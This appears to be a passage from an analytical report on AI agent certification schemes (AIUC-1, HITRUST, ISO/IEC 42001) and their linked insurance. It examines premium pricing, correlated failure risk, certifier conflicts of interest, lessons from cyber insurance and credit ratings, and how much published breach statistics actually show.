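Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that customers who use a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of insurers share risks. But this cover does not appear to be automatic, because Kvist described the certificate and the policy as separate purchases, each with a yearly fee, that appeal to many of the same companies. A shop that sees an AIUC-1 badge should therefore ask whether the vendor has a policy.

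The shop may have trouble recovering its losses even if the vendor is insured. Liability insurance generally pays when the policyholder owes somebody compensation. If the sales contract caps the vendor's liability at one month's fees, its insurer may owe no more than that, however much the shop has lost. Insurance Journal says AIUC's cover is for vendors and their customers, so the shop should check whether the policy names it as an insured party or whether it would have to claim against the vendor.

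### The advertised $50 million

A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay. When AIUC launched in July 2025, more than six months before the ElevenLabs announcement, it said its policies covered up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. That is the highest limit AIUC advertised, and no account of the ElevenLabs policy reports that ElevenLabs bought that much coverage.

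It also matters whether a limit applies to each claim or to all claims in a year combined. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents. If a single policy covered all of them and paid at most $50 million a year, that would come to about $17 per agent. The $50 million would be plenty if a few agents failed, but far too little if many failed together.

No account of the policy mentions a claim, paid or refused. Until a large claim comes in, outsiders cannot tell how the insurer interprets the policy's terms. Kvist expected AIUC to lose money at first while it gathered data, according to TBPN Digest.

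### Who carries the risk

Under AIUC's plan, insurers would pay claims, not AIUC itself. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers hold the risk and may pass some of it on to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. At Lloyd's, a firm with a similar role is called a coverholder. AgentInsured says it earns a commission for accepting risks within agreed criteria, while the insurers behind it bear any loss.

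Stan writes that the certifying body "also underwrites the risk". This is fair in the sense that AIUC helps select and price the risks, but AIUC does not pay when an agent fails. Dattani's reason for having large insurers pay is that they spread their risk over many kinds of business and have paid claims for centuries. A bank would probably rather rely on one of them than on a startup.

AIUC's incentive depends on how the insurers pay it. Dattani said its pay would depend on the insurers' profit on the policies, so it would receive much less or nothing after large losses. Why You Should Join describes a weaker link between pay and losses, in which AIUC earns commissions on the premiums it brings in and possibly a bonus if claims stay low. A commission on premiums rewards selling more policies, even to companies with poor controls. AIUC has not published a contract that would show which description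 is right.

Under either arrangement, AIUC can lose income but doesn't have to pay the claims. Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. That gives AIUC a reason to find faults, but it may not remove the conflict of interest in certifying its own customers.

AIUC's investors have put in money to run the company, not to pay claims. AIUC raised a $15 million seed round in 2025, and Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, wrote in September 2026 that it had raised $40 million. Neely does not name the investors or say whether the $40 million is a new round or the total so far.

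### A premium for the refund agent

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose people try to trick the refund agent 400 times a year, and 10 of 400 attacks succeed in testing, a rate of 2.5%. Nine in ten successful attacks cost $1,000 each, and one in ten costs $50,000 because the attacker repeats the trick before anyone notices. The policy has no retention and a limit of $20,000 per incident.

The insurer therefore pays $1,000 for nine incidents and $20,000 for the tenth, an average of $2,900. It wants to spend 60% of the premium on claims and keep the rest for commission, costs and profit:

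premium = attacks per year × success rate × average payment ÷ share for claims

= 400 × 0.025 × $2,900 ÷ 0.6 ≈ $48,300

The company then installs a better input filter, and only one attack in 400 succeeds.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in 400 tests | 10 | 1 |
| Expected incidents a year | 10 | 1 |
| Expected claims a year | $29,000 | $2,900 |
| Premium | About $48,300 | About $4,800 |
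| Expected loss above the limit, which the company bears | $30,000 | $3,000 |

The fix saves the company about $43,500 a year in premiums, which is a strong incentive if the insurer trusts the tests. But one failure in 400 trials is weak evidence, because the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, and at that rate the premium should be about $23,000. A cautious insurer would charge something in between, so the company wouldn't get the full saving.

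The number of attacks is even harder to estimate, because testers can measure how often an attack works but not how often people will try it. If word of a successful trick spreads and attempts rise from 400 to 4,000, expected claims rise tenfold even though the test results stay the same.

### One fault in a hundred agents

Suppose the insurer sells the same policy to 100 companies that have made the same fix. It collects about $483,000 a year in premiums and expects to pay $290,000 in claims. If the incidents are independent, claims in most years will fall between about $160,000 and $420,000. One company's bad year has little effect on the insurer because 99 others are also paying premiums.

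But all 100 agents run on the same model and use the same filter. One weekend, attackers find a wording that gets past both. Each company suffers 50 incidents before Monday, and each incident costs the insurer the usual average of $2,900. The total is $14.5 million, or 30 years of premiums. Adding more customers with the same model would only have increased the loss.

If a weekend like this came once in 50 years on average, it would add $290,000 a year to the expected claims, so the insurer would have to double its prices. It would also need $14.5 million available in the year it happened. An insurer that ignored the possibility would probably seem to have priced correctly for a long time, since the chance of going ten years without such a weekend is about 82%.

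AIUC would lose far less than the insurers. If it earned a 20% commission on premiums, losing all of that commission would cost it about $97,000 for the year. It would also lose the insurers' trust.

An insurer can protect itself by limiting how much it pays out for each company per year. With a $100,000 limit, it would pay $10 million for the bad weekend, and the companies would bear the other $4.5 million. A $100 cap in each company's payment software would reduce the total loss, unless the companies had all bought the same faulty payment software.

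Failures like this have already happened in ordinary computing. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Insurers have refused to cover some of the largest shared risks. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks.

Kvist concedes that nobody knows how large the worst AI losses might be. On The Cognitive Revolution, he pointed to American nuclear power, where operators must buy insurance and accept liability even for a supplier's fault. Their liability is capped, and by his account the government takes on losses above about $15 billion. He also expects insurers to issue catastrophe bonds, according to TBPN Digest. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. No comparable public scheme backs AIUC's policies,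 so losses above a policy's limit fall on the vendor, its customers or anyone the agent harmed.

### What happened with cyber insurance

AIUC's founders argue that insurance makes products safer. Their favourite example is the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia in 1752, which they credit with early building rules and inspections. They also cite the car insurers that paid for crash tests. Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record, and it is a closer comparison because it also deals with software, attackers and new kinds of loss.

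Many cyber insurers had little idea what to charge. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, studied policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some had guessed their prices, looked at what competitors charged or adapted rates from other kinds of insurance. Many used flat rates, and only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for the customer's security controls.

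*Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2020) concluded that cyber insurance was a weak form of governance. Insurers asked more about procedures than about technical safeguards, rarely required basic security measures in their contracts, and offered discounts that gave companies only a marginal reason to invest in security. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a study by the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise found that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. Competition discouraged stricter rules because customers could switch to an insurer that asked fewer questions.

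Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, changed this for a while. When claims rose sharply around 2020, insurers raised prices steeply and often refused to cover companies that lacked multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) or secure backups. This is the best evidence that insurers can raise standards, though they did so only after heavy losses.

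Whether the new demands reduced attacks is less clear. Insurers' claims soon fell as a share of premiums, but higher premiums would have caused that even if the number of attacks had stayed the same. Marsh McLennan (2023), in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments*, compared companies' security questionnaires with their claims and found that those that hardened their systems, for instance by removing insecure settings, were much less likely to have an incident. These companies may be more careful in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much the hardening itself helped, or whether an insurer had prompted it.

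HITRUST has tied its certificates to this older kind of insurance. A group of Lloyd's insurers led by Trium Cyber offers cyber cover to HITRUST-certified organisations and uses their assessment results in underwriting. The arrangement rewards good security across the company, whereas AIUC's policies cover what a particular agent does. Cyber policies mainly cover events such as breaches and outages, so they might not cover a refund that an agent paid using its own valid credentials.

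### Will agents be different?

The best reason to expect a better result for agents is that outsiders can test them before an insurer sells a policy. Cyber insurers relied heavily on questionnaires, and a company could claim a safeguard that barely worked. With AIUC-1, the insurer gets results from tests that attack the agent, and new results every quarter. Kvist also expects agents to have many fairly small incidents, which would let insurers learn from losses in the millions before they take on losses in the billions.

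Insurers may also have more bargaining power this time. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that conventional policies were not designed for AI agents and that disputes may already be forming. Before this, cyber insurers and their customers spent years in court over whether older policies covered computer failures. AI exclusions written by the Insurance Services Office, an American body that drafts standard policy wording, are now spreading through standard business policies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*. A vendor whose ordinary policy excludes AI has to buy separate cover, and the insurer can then set conditions.

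But the kind of competition that weakened cyber insurance already exists in insurance for AI agents. Cowbell launched its policy for small and medium-sized companies in November 2026, a month after Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reported that another startup had arrived. A vendor can avoid AIUC's tests if a rival asks only for a questionnaire.

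Kvist believes insurers have an incentive to be honest about risk. He told VentureBeat that an insurer that exaggerates risk will lose customers to a cheaper competitor, while one that understates it will have to pay the claims. An insurer that overcharges loses customers within months, but if the biggest losses are rare, one that understates risk may not face them for years, and by then it may have taken most of the market.

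The data could also go out of date before it becomes useful. Dattani himself said that a policy priced on historical AI data would suit systems older than today's language models. Quarterly tests help keep the data current, but they only identify the agent's weaknesses. An insurer still needs real claims to learn what those weaknesses cost.

The savings may be too small to change what vendors do. Kvist confirmed that certification costs roughly five to six figures, depending on the product. In the invented example, the better filter saves $43,500 a year in premiums, which might not cover the cost of the certificate. Many vendors will therefore buy the certificate and the insurance mainly to win customers. Labenz described one founder who wanted insurance because it would reassure large buyers, although his agents had so far behaved well. A vendor like that has a strong incentive to choose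 the cheapest policy its customers will accept, so how much the policy covers depends largely on whether those customers read the exclusions.

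## How independent is the certifier?

AIUC is a separate company from the vendors it certifies, so it meets the basic definition of a third party. But it earns money from their certificates and the accompanying insurance, and it does most of the scheme's work itself. ISO's system divides the same work among several organisations, and HITRUST's falls in between.

| Role | AIUC-1 | HITRUST's AI assessment | ISO/IEC 42001 |
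|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | AIUC, advised by a consortium | HITRUST | ISO, by a vote of national standards bodies |
| Accredits the auditors | AIUC | HITRUST | National accreditation bodies |
| Audits documents and controls | An accredited firm that the vendor chooses | An accredited firm that the vendor chooses | A certification body that the company chooses |
| Attacks the system | AIUC | The vendor, or testers it hires | Nobody, unless the company arranges it |
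| Decides on the certificate | AIUC | HITRUST | The certification body |
| Pays for the assessment | The vendor | The vendor | The company |
| Sells related products | AIUC helps design and sell insurance | HITRUST sells its assessment software | ISO sells copies of the standard; certifiers sell other audits |

In all three schemes, the company under assessment pays. The schemes differ in who can check the certifier's work and overrule it.

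### Who has a say in the rules

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, and they vote on each draft standard. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the members taking part in the committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A company that dislikes a clause can lobby its national body but can't remove the clause by itself.

AIUC makes the final decisions on AIUC-1, and some of the companies that advise it also hold AIUC-1 certificates, including ElevenLabs and UiPath. CIO Influence reports that UiPath is a "Founding Technical Contributor" to the standard. KPMG, the first of the Big Four accounting firms to get an AI capability certified, has also joined the consortium.

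Companies that run agents know how agents fail, so a standard written without them would probably be worse. The risk is that they could use their influence to keep out requirements that would be expensive for them. For example, AIUC-1 leaves human approval for sensitive tool calls supplemental, which saves money for a vendor whose agent has no approval step. Nothing suggests that a contributor has blocked a requirement for this reason, but buyers could check more easily if AIUC published who proposed and opposed each revision.

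### How ISO accreditation works

A firm that wants to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain. The body's assessors compare the firm's procedures with ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. They visit the firm's office, read client files and check the auditors' qualifications. They also do a witness audit, in which they watch the firm's auditors at work with a real client. Once the firm is accredited, the assessors return regularly, and the accreditation body can suspend its accreditation.

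Accreditation bodies can't certify companies or sell them advice. Within a certifier, the people who did an audit can't decide on the certificate. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another through the Global Accreditation Cooperation. Companies still pay certifiers, and certifiers pay accreditation bodies. But neither ISO nor ANAB gets a fee when a company passes.

ANAB accredited Sensiba for ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2025. AIUC first gave Sensiba provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 while a witness audit was under way, and made full accreditation depend on completing that audit. Formally, this looks much like ANAB's method, but AIUC has a different stake in the outcome. By withdrawing Sensiba's accreditation, ANAB would lose one fee-paying firm, while AIUC would lose a firm that recommends AIUC-1 to its own clients.

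Self-accreditation also puts the auditors in an awkward position. They review AIUC's own test results as part of the evidence, and several requirements call for records of the tester's qualifications and independence. An auditor who thought AIUC's attacks on the refund agent were too easy would have to criticise the company that controls its accreditation. A buyer who thinks an ISO certifier did a careless audit can complain to the accreditation body, but no equivalent body oversees AIUC. Zeltser writes that calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority.

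HITRUST has the same gap because it both accredits its assessors and decides who gets certified. But it does not produce the main evidence, so its review is at least a check on someone else's work.

AIUC could close much of the gap in independence by getting accredited, without giving up its standard. ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for bodies that certify products, and accreditation bodies assess certifiers against it. A certifier has to identify risks to its impartiality, including financial ones, and show how it removes or reduces them. It also needs a mechanism, usually a committee, that lets outside parties monitor its impartiality. AIUC would have to explain to the accreditation body how it keeps insurance sales from influencing certificates.

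### The case against combining the roles

Zeltser raises three structural concerns about AIUC-1. He considers the most consequential to be AIUC's combination of roles, which he calls the "incentive chain". He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

Suppose that in the refund agent's last retest, 2 of 40 forged delivery notes still produce a payment because the vendor has set its cap at $1,000. AIUC wrote the standard without a pass mark, so it has to decide whether two failures are acceptable, and its testers decide whether 40 attempts were enough. If AIUC refuses the certificate, it may lose the vendor's yearly fee and a likely insurance customer. The auditor can object, but AIUC makes the decision. Zeltser's point is that buyers have no outside body to rely on if AIUC passes an agent it should have failed, though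 he doesn't claim that this has happened.

This problem is worse because, according to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC's own team helps applicants close gaps before the tests. If that team recommended an input filter and the filter then failed, AIUC's testers would be reporting on a colleague's advice. ISO's rules for 42001 certifiers forbid this kind of consulting. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that "functionally independent" people should review high-risk systems. It could follow that advice by separating the staff who prepare vendors from the staff who attack their agents.

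Zeltser's closest precedent is the credit-rating business, where companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them. This arrangement contributed to the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The effect of payment is clearer in the 1970s, because Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's did the same.

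Credit rating agencies are an imperfect comparison for AIUC. An issuer who disliked one agency's rating could go to another for the same kind of rating, whereas every AIUC-1 applicant is currently tested by AIUC's testers. Regulators also wrote credit ratings into their rules, so agencies kept their customers even when investors doubted them. No law requires AIUC-1, so AIUC will lose business if buyers stop respecting it. But a vendor that finds AIUC too strict can choose a different scheme, including one that involves only a document review.

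### Do losses fall on AIUC?

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business corrects the problem. In Zeltser's summary, AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies, which gives it a reason to be strict that the rating agencies lacked. But under AIUC's plan, insurers pay the claims, while AIUC risks its commission and its relationship with those insurers, which weakens the argument.

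An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose AIUC would make $40,000 in profit from certifying a weak agent and $10,000 in commission on its policy. The agent's weakness adds $100,000 to the claims an insurer can expect. If AIUC bears a share *s* of those extra claims, it gains this much by passing the agent:

gain = $50,000 − *s* × $100,000

| AIUC's share of the extra claims | Cost to AIUC | Gain from passing the agent |
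|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $50,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 |
| 100% | $100,000 | −$50,000 |

The extra claims would give AIUC a reason to refuse only if it had to bear more than half of them. A plain commission on premiums puts AIUC in the top row of the table. A commission that depends on the insurers' profit moves it down the table, but only to a limited extent, because AIUC can lose no more than the commission. If the insurers calculated that commission policy by policy, AIUC would lose at most $10,000 here and still come out $40,000 ahead. If they calculated it across all policies, one bad agent could also reduce what AIUC earns on the others.

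The founders' better argument is about reputation. Suppose AIUC's future business with its insurers is worth $10 million, and passing this agent raises the chance of losing it by one percentage point. The expected cost is $100,000, twice what AIUC gains. But the argument works only if the insurers can tell lax certification from bad luck. That takes many claims, and no account of AIUC's first policy mentions any. A startup that needs to show investors growth this year may also care less about what insurers will conclude in five years.

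The reply also has a broader weakness. A certified agent may have no AIUC policy, and if it fails, no insurer pays and AIUC loses no commission. The same is true of losses that the policy excludes or that do not exceed the retention. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a reason to look hard for expensive failures that its insurers cover, but much less reason to look for others.

AIUC could make the argument much stronger by paying a fixed share of every claim out of its own money and publishing the percentage. It has raised about $40 million, so it could not cover much of a large loss, and in this example even a 20% share would not be enough. Publishing the percentage would at least show buyers how much of the founders' reply is true.

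### When the vendor picks the auditor

Insurance doesn't address Zeltser's other concern, that vendors choose their own auditors. An audit firm that asks for more evidence than its competitors may not get next year's work. AIUC runs the attacks, so the vendor can't shop around for an easier tester, but it can look for an auditor who won't ask why the refund agent's cap is $1,000, or who accepts a log that nobody reads.

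Similar concerns have been raised about SOC 2 audits. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, has reported accountants' warnings that a push for high-volume SOC work "may come at the cost of quality and objectivity". It has also covered the risks posed by compliance software companies, which can refer customers to auditors and supply some of the audit evidence. An auditor that depends on such a company for new clients has an added incentive to overlook problems.

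The best evidence on what happens when companies pick and pay their auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside environmental auditor each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, of which 233 were randomly assigned to a new arrangement and 240 stayed under the existing one.

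The new arrangement changed the auditors' incentives in several ways at once:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit;
- other technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than the auditors' character. In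 response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

This applies fairly well to the firms that audit AIUC-1's documents and settings, because vendors select and pay them just as the factories did. It applies less to the attacks AIUC runs on agents, because AIUC isn't competing with other testers for the same certificate, though it does want the vendor to renew. A smoke reading is also easier to repeat than an attack on an agent, whose answers vary from one run to the next. The researchers changed everything at once, so nobody can say how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

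The repeat measurements would be the easiest part to copy. Another laboratory could attack a random fifth of certified agents with its own prompts. If AIUC had recorded no unauthorised refunds in 40 attempts and the laboratory got six in 40, somebody would have to explain the difference. HITRUST reviews its assessors' files but doesn't test the systems again. An outside body could also assign auditors and pay them from a common pool. This would be better than having AIUC do it, which under the present setup would give AIUC still more power over the auditors.

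### What happened with privacy seals

A lenient certifier can also attract untrustworthy customers. In the early 2000s, websites paid TRUSTe for a seal about their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked sites with the seal against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service he advised. SiteAdvisor signed up at websites with fresh email addresses to see how much spam followed, and downloaded their programs to look for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

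Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Honest, well-known sites had little need for a seal, while dubious ones had a lot to gain from it, and TRUSTe's rules didn't keep them out. Sites with a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau did slightly better than average, so the result doesn't show that paid certificates are unreliable in general. The comparison was also partly unfair to TRUSTe, because a site could send a lot of spam and still follow its published privacy policy.

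AIUC-1 should be harder to misuse. It costs five to six figures, and a vendor can't pass by honestly describing a bad agent. But the vendors who want it most are probably those with the most worried buyers, and some of those buyers are right to worry, so the scheme needs to turn some applicants away. AIUC doesn't publish how many agents fail or give up. Buyers could judge its strictness better from that figure than from a list of agents that passed.

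A certifier may not carry out the checks it promises. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of certified sites between 2006 and 2013, while telling the public that it reviewed every site each year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. AIUC promises quarterly tests and also records whether they happened.

### More auditors in 2026

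At the start of 2026, AIUC-1 had Schellman as its first audit firm. By November, at least seven firms offered audits, and most of them have other business that careless audits could harm. BSI, for example, would risk a reputation it has built over more than a century.

Having more audit firms also gives a vendor that wants an easy audit more choice. Gujarat had many auditors, and competition among them didn't make them honest. The new firms don't take over any of AIUC's roles either.

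### What the AICPA gains

The October agreement with the AICPA could matter more, since the AICPA already polices accountants. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the two organisations developed the new certification together, are piloting it and expect a full launch in early 2027. Nothing in its account gives the AICPA control over AIUC-1's wording, the accreditation of its auditors or the test attacks on agents. Until the partners publish terms that say otherwise, the safer assumption for buyers is that AIUC keeps control of all three.

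The AICPA still has authority over the SOC 2 half. It is revising the criteria and will accept public comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). An accounting firm that signs a SOC 2 report must follow the profession's independence rules, including clarifications for this kind of work from the AICPA's ethics committee that apply from June 2026. Other accountants review a sample of the firm's work, normally every three years. The AICPA has told those reviewers how to spot poor SOC 2 work (Journal of Accountancy).

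Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that accountants have the credibility to help solve AI's trust problem. The magazine is promoting its own readers, and the AICPA's members stand to earn fees from the new offering. The argument still has some merit. A state can revoke an accountant's licence, so the auditor answers to someone other than AIUC and the vendor. But the complaints about quick SOC 2 work show that the risk of losing a licence doesn't always produce a careful audit.

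The combined product could subject AIUC's testing to more scrutiny from accountants. Professional standards require accountants who rely on a specialist's work in an attestation to consider how competent and objective the specialist is. If AIUC's attack results count as a specialist's work, the accountant would have to consider whether AIUC is objective enough, given that it also sells insurance and accredits the accountant's own firm. A good accountant might then want to see the raw results, watch some of the attacks or have another team repeat them.

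None of this would apply to every AIUC-1 certificate. Vendors can presumably still buy one without SOC 2, and BSI can't sign the SOC 2 half of a combined report because it is not an American accounting firm. A shop that receives a combined report should check who signed each part, because the accountant is bound by professional rules when giving an opinion on who can log in to the payment system, while the count of forged notes that got past the refund agent still comes from AIUC.

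## Do certified systems fail less often?

Nobody has shown that certified systems fail less often. AIUC-1 has about a dozen publicly known holders, most of them certified for less than a year. HITRUST publishes a very low breach rate, but that rate covers breaches of whole IT environments rather than failures of AI products.

### Who holds an AIUC-1 certificate

Companies with AIUC-1 certification can add it to their entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry, and at least nine have done so. The table draws on the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for ElevenLabs* (2025) and its entries for Alpharun, Ada, Pointer, Recraft, Intercom, UiPath, Immobiliare.it and Fieldguide. The last row comes from Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

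| Holder | What its AI does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Alpharun | Coaches sales staff | 21 July 2025 |
| Ada | Customer service | 22 July 2025 |
| Pointer | Automates office workflows | 16 October 2025 |
| Recraft | Generates images and designs | 4 January 2026 |
| Intercom | Customer service, through its agent Fin | 11 January 2026 |
| ElevenLabs | Voice agents | 21 January 2026 |
| UiPath | Automates business processes | 26 February 2026 |
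| Immobiliare.it | Answers property enquiries by voice | 12 March 2026 |
| Fieldguide | Supports audit and advisory firms | 13 April 2026 |
| BlackLine | Financial operations | 18 November 2026 (announcement) |

Press coverage also mentions KPMG and Lovable, whose AI builds apps. Harvey, the legal AI company, has reportedly passed AIUC's tests, which would bring the total to 13. The true total may be higher because listing is voluntary.

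The companies' announcements also suggest that there are few certificate holders, since several claim a first in their category. UiPath was the first "enterprise automation platform" to be certified, Fieldguide (2026) the first AI platform for audit and advisory, and BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform".

One certificate holder can have many agents. UiPath's certificate covers agents in three of its products, according to TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* (2026), and ElevenLabs' platform runs millions of agents that customers have configured differently.

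Nearly all of the 13 certificate holders sell software for office work, sales or customer service. None is known for an agent that treats patients, controls machinery or shops on a consumer's behalf, and none of the companies that develop the leading general-purpose models holds a certificate. Ada and Fin do the same kind of work as the refund agent, but their registry entries don't show whether the certified version could pay anyone.

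The registry is also a poor guide to who is certified today. In late August 2026, it still showed the July 2025 dates for Ada and Alpharun, although an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months. The companies may have renewed without anyone updating the page, or their certificates may have lapsed. Most entries give the version as "v1.0", even though AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

### Who holds HITRUST's AI certificate

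Holders of HITRUST's AI certificate are even harder to find. HDAI (2026), a health analytics company, announced in February 2026 that it had earned an r2 certification and the AI certificate together. Its products make predictions from health data, so this example doesn't show how the assessment applies to an agent that takes actions. HITRUST doesn't publish the number of AI certificates in its annual report on the programme.

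Some AI companies hold only HITRUST's general security certificate, which is easy to mistake for its AI certificate. TechIntelPro reported that ASAPP, which sells a customer-service agent, had earned an "e1 certification for AI security", but the article describes the general e1. Hippocratic AI, whose agents talk to patients about non-diagnostic matters, also has an e1, according to 24x7 Magazine. Including such companies would overstate how many hold the AI certificate.

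### What HITRUST's 99.62% measures

HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026) states that 99.62% of certified environments did not report a breach in 2025. An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers, so one company can have several. The figure was 99.36% in 2022 and 2023, and 99.41% in 2024.

HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways:

- Certified organisations must, by contract, report any breach they identify in the certified environment.
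- Assessors ask r2 holders about breaches at the interim assessment.
- HITRUST's staff watch public sources for breaches that nobody reported to them.

These checks are better than relying on goodwill, but they can miss breaches. The interim assessment applies only to the r2, which makes up about two-thirds of active certificates. Public sources are also incomplete. The *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* found that only 36 American states require companies to report breaches to a state agency (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 2026). Companies also can't report breaches they haven't noticed. HITRUST's report cites an IBM estimate that healthcare breaches took 279 days to identify, so a typical breach that began in May 2025 would have been identified in February 2026.

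In its press release on the same report, HITRUST changed "did not report a breach" to "remained breach-free", a stronger claim than the data supports.

The report gives percentages without the number of environments or breaches, so readers can't check the claim in its opening letter that the programme's outcomes are "statistically proven". If HITRUST had 1,000 certified environments, breaches would have fallen from about six in 2024 to four in 2025, which could easily be luck. With 10,000, they would have fallen from 59 to 38, which would be harder to attribute to luck.

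HITRUST also states that 0.56% of environments reported a breach "over the prior four years". This is almost exactly the average of the four yearly rates, so it is probably a yearly rate. An environment that stayed certified throughout and faced each year's rate would have had about a 2.2% chance of reporting at least one breach, which is still low but four times the published figure.

### The comparison with other companies

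HITRUST compares its figure with four surveys in which 40% or more of companies had suffered a breach. The surveys cover much more than HITRUST's figure does. The British one includes attacks as well as breaches, anywhere in the business, over the past 12 months. Another covers any data breach a company has ever had. If a criminal got into a marketing manager's mailbox, the company would count as breached in these surveys, but HITRUST would count the incident only if the mailbox was part of the certified environment.

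A check against government records is more informative. American healthcare organisations must report breaches of patient data to the Department of Health and Human Services, which publishes those that affect 500 people or more. The department published 710 in 2025, and HITRUST found that none of the 50 largest occurred in a certified environment.

The absence of certified environments among the 50 breaches is stronger evidence for certification if a larger share of healthcare environments is certified, but HITRUST doesn't report that share. If 2% of the environments that could suffer a breach of this size were certified, there would be a 36% chance that none of the 50 breaches hit one, even if certification did nothing. At 5%, the chance would be about 8%. HITRUST could strengthen the test by checking all 710 breaches and publishing the share of environments that are certified.

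### How a useless certificate could look effective

Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, and more likely to pass. This alone can produce a large difference in breach rates between certified and uncertified companies. In the following invented example, careful companies have a 1% chance of a breach each year and careless ones a 10% chance, whether or not they are certified.

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected breaches a year | Breach rate |
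|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 1,000 | 100 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 1.8% |
| Not certified | 1,000 | 7,900 | 10 + 790 = 800 | 9.0% |

Certified companies have one-fifth the breach rate of uncertified companies only because so few of them are careless. If half of the certified companies' 20 breaches happen outside the certified environment and aren't counted, their rate falls to 0.9%, and certification appears to prevent nine in ten breaches.

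A fair comparison would match each certified company with an uncertified one of the same size and industry, with similar data and security budget. HITRUST has no such comparison group.

HITRUST's report has some evidence that companies improve after they join. In 2025, i1 holders averaged 5.2 corrective action plans per assessment, while returning i1 customers averaged 2.6. For the r2, the averages were 7.2 and 6.4. The work of getting certified probably explains part of the difference, since a company has to make progress on its plans. But HITRUST compared returning customers with all customers, not with their own earlier results, and companies that struggled may have chosen not to return.

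Even if certification were proven to reduce breaches, we would learn little about whether it prevents failures by AI agents. The $900 refund, for example, leaked no data, so most people wouldn't call it a breach. The figures for 2022 and 2023 also predate the AI certificate.

HITRUST says the requirements for its AI certificate covered over 97% of the techniques for attacking AI that it observed in early 2026, TechIntelPro reported. A technique counts as covered if at least one requirement addresses it, so the figure doesn't measure how many attacks fail.

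### No known failures so far

There appears to be no public report of a security flaw, harmful action or insurance claim involving an AIUC-1-certified agent or a product with HITRUST's AI certificate since it was certified. Buyers therefore have no public example of how either certifier responds when a certified product fails, such as whether it suspends the certificate or orders new tests.

This record is too short to be reassuring. If the ten holders in the table have all kept their certificates, they had been certified for about nine years combined by early December 2026. By the rule of three, with years in place of tests, no known incidents in nine years gives a 95% upper bound of 3/9 incidents per holder per year, or one every three years. The true rate could be far lower.

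That calculation also assumes that every incident becomes public. If only one in ten does, the upper bound rises to more than three incidents per holder each year. Companies can easily keep an agent's mistakes private, because data breach laws don't require them to report errors such as a mistaken refund.

When a certified company has a publicised incident, it will count against the company's AIUC-1 certificate only if it involved the certified agent, in a configuration the audit covered, while the certificate was valid. The theft of a customer list from the company's sales department, for example, would not count, because AIUC-1 was never meant to prevent that.

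### A study that could answer the question

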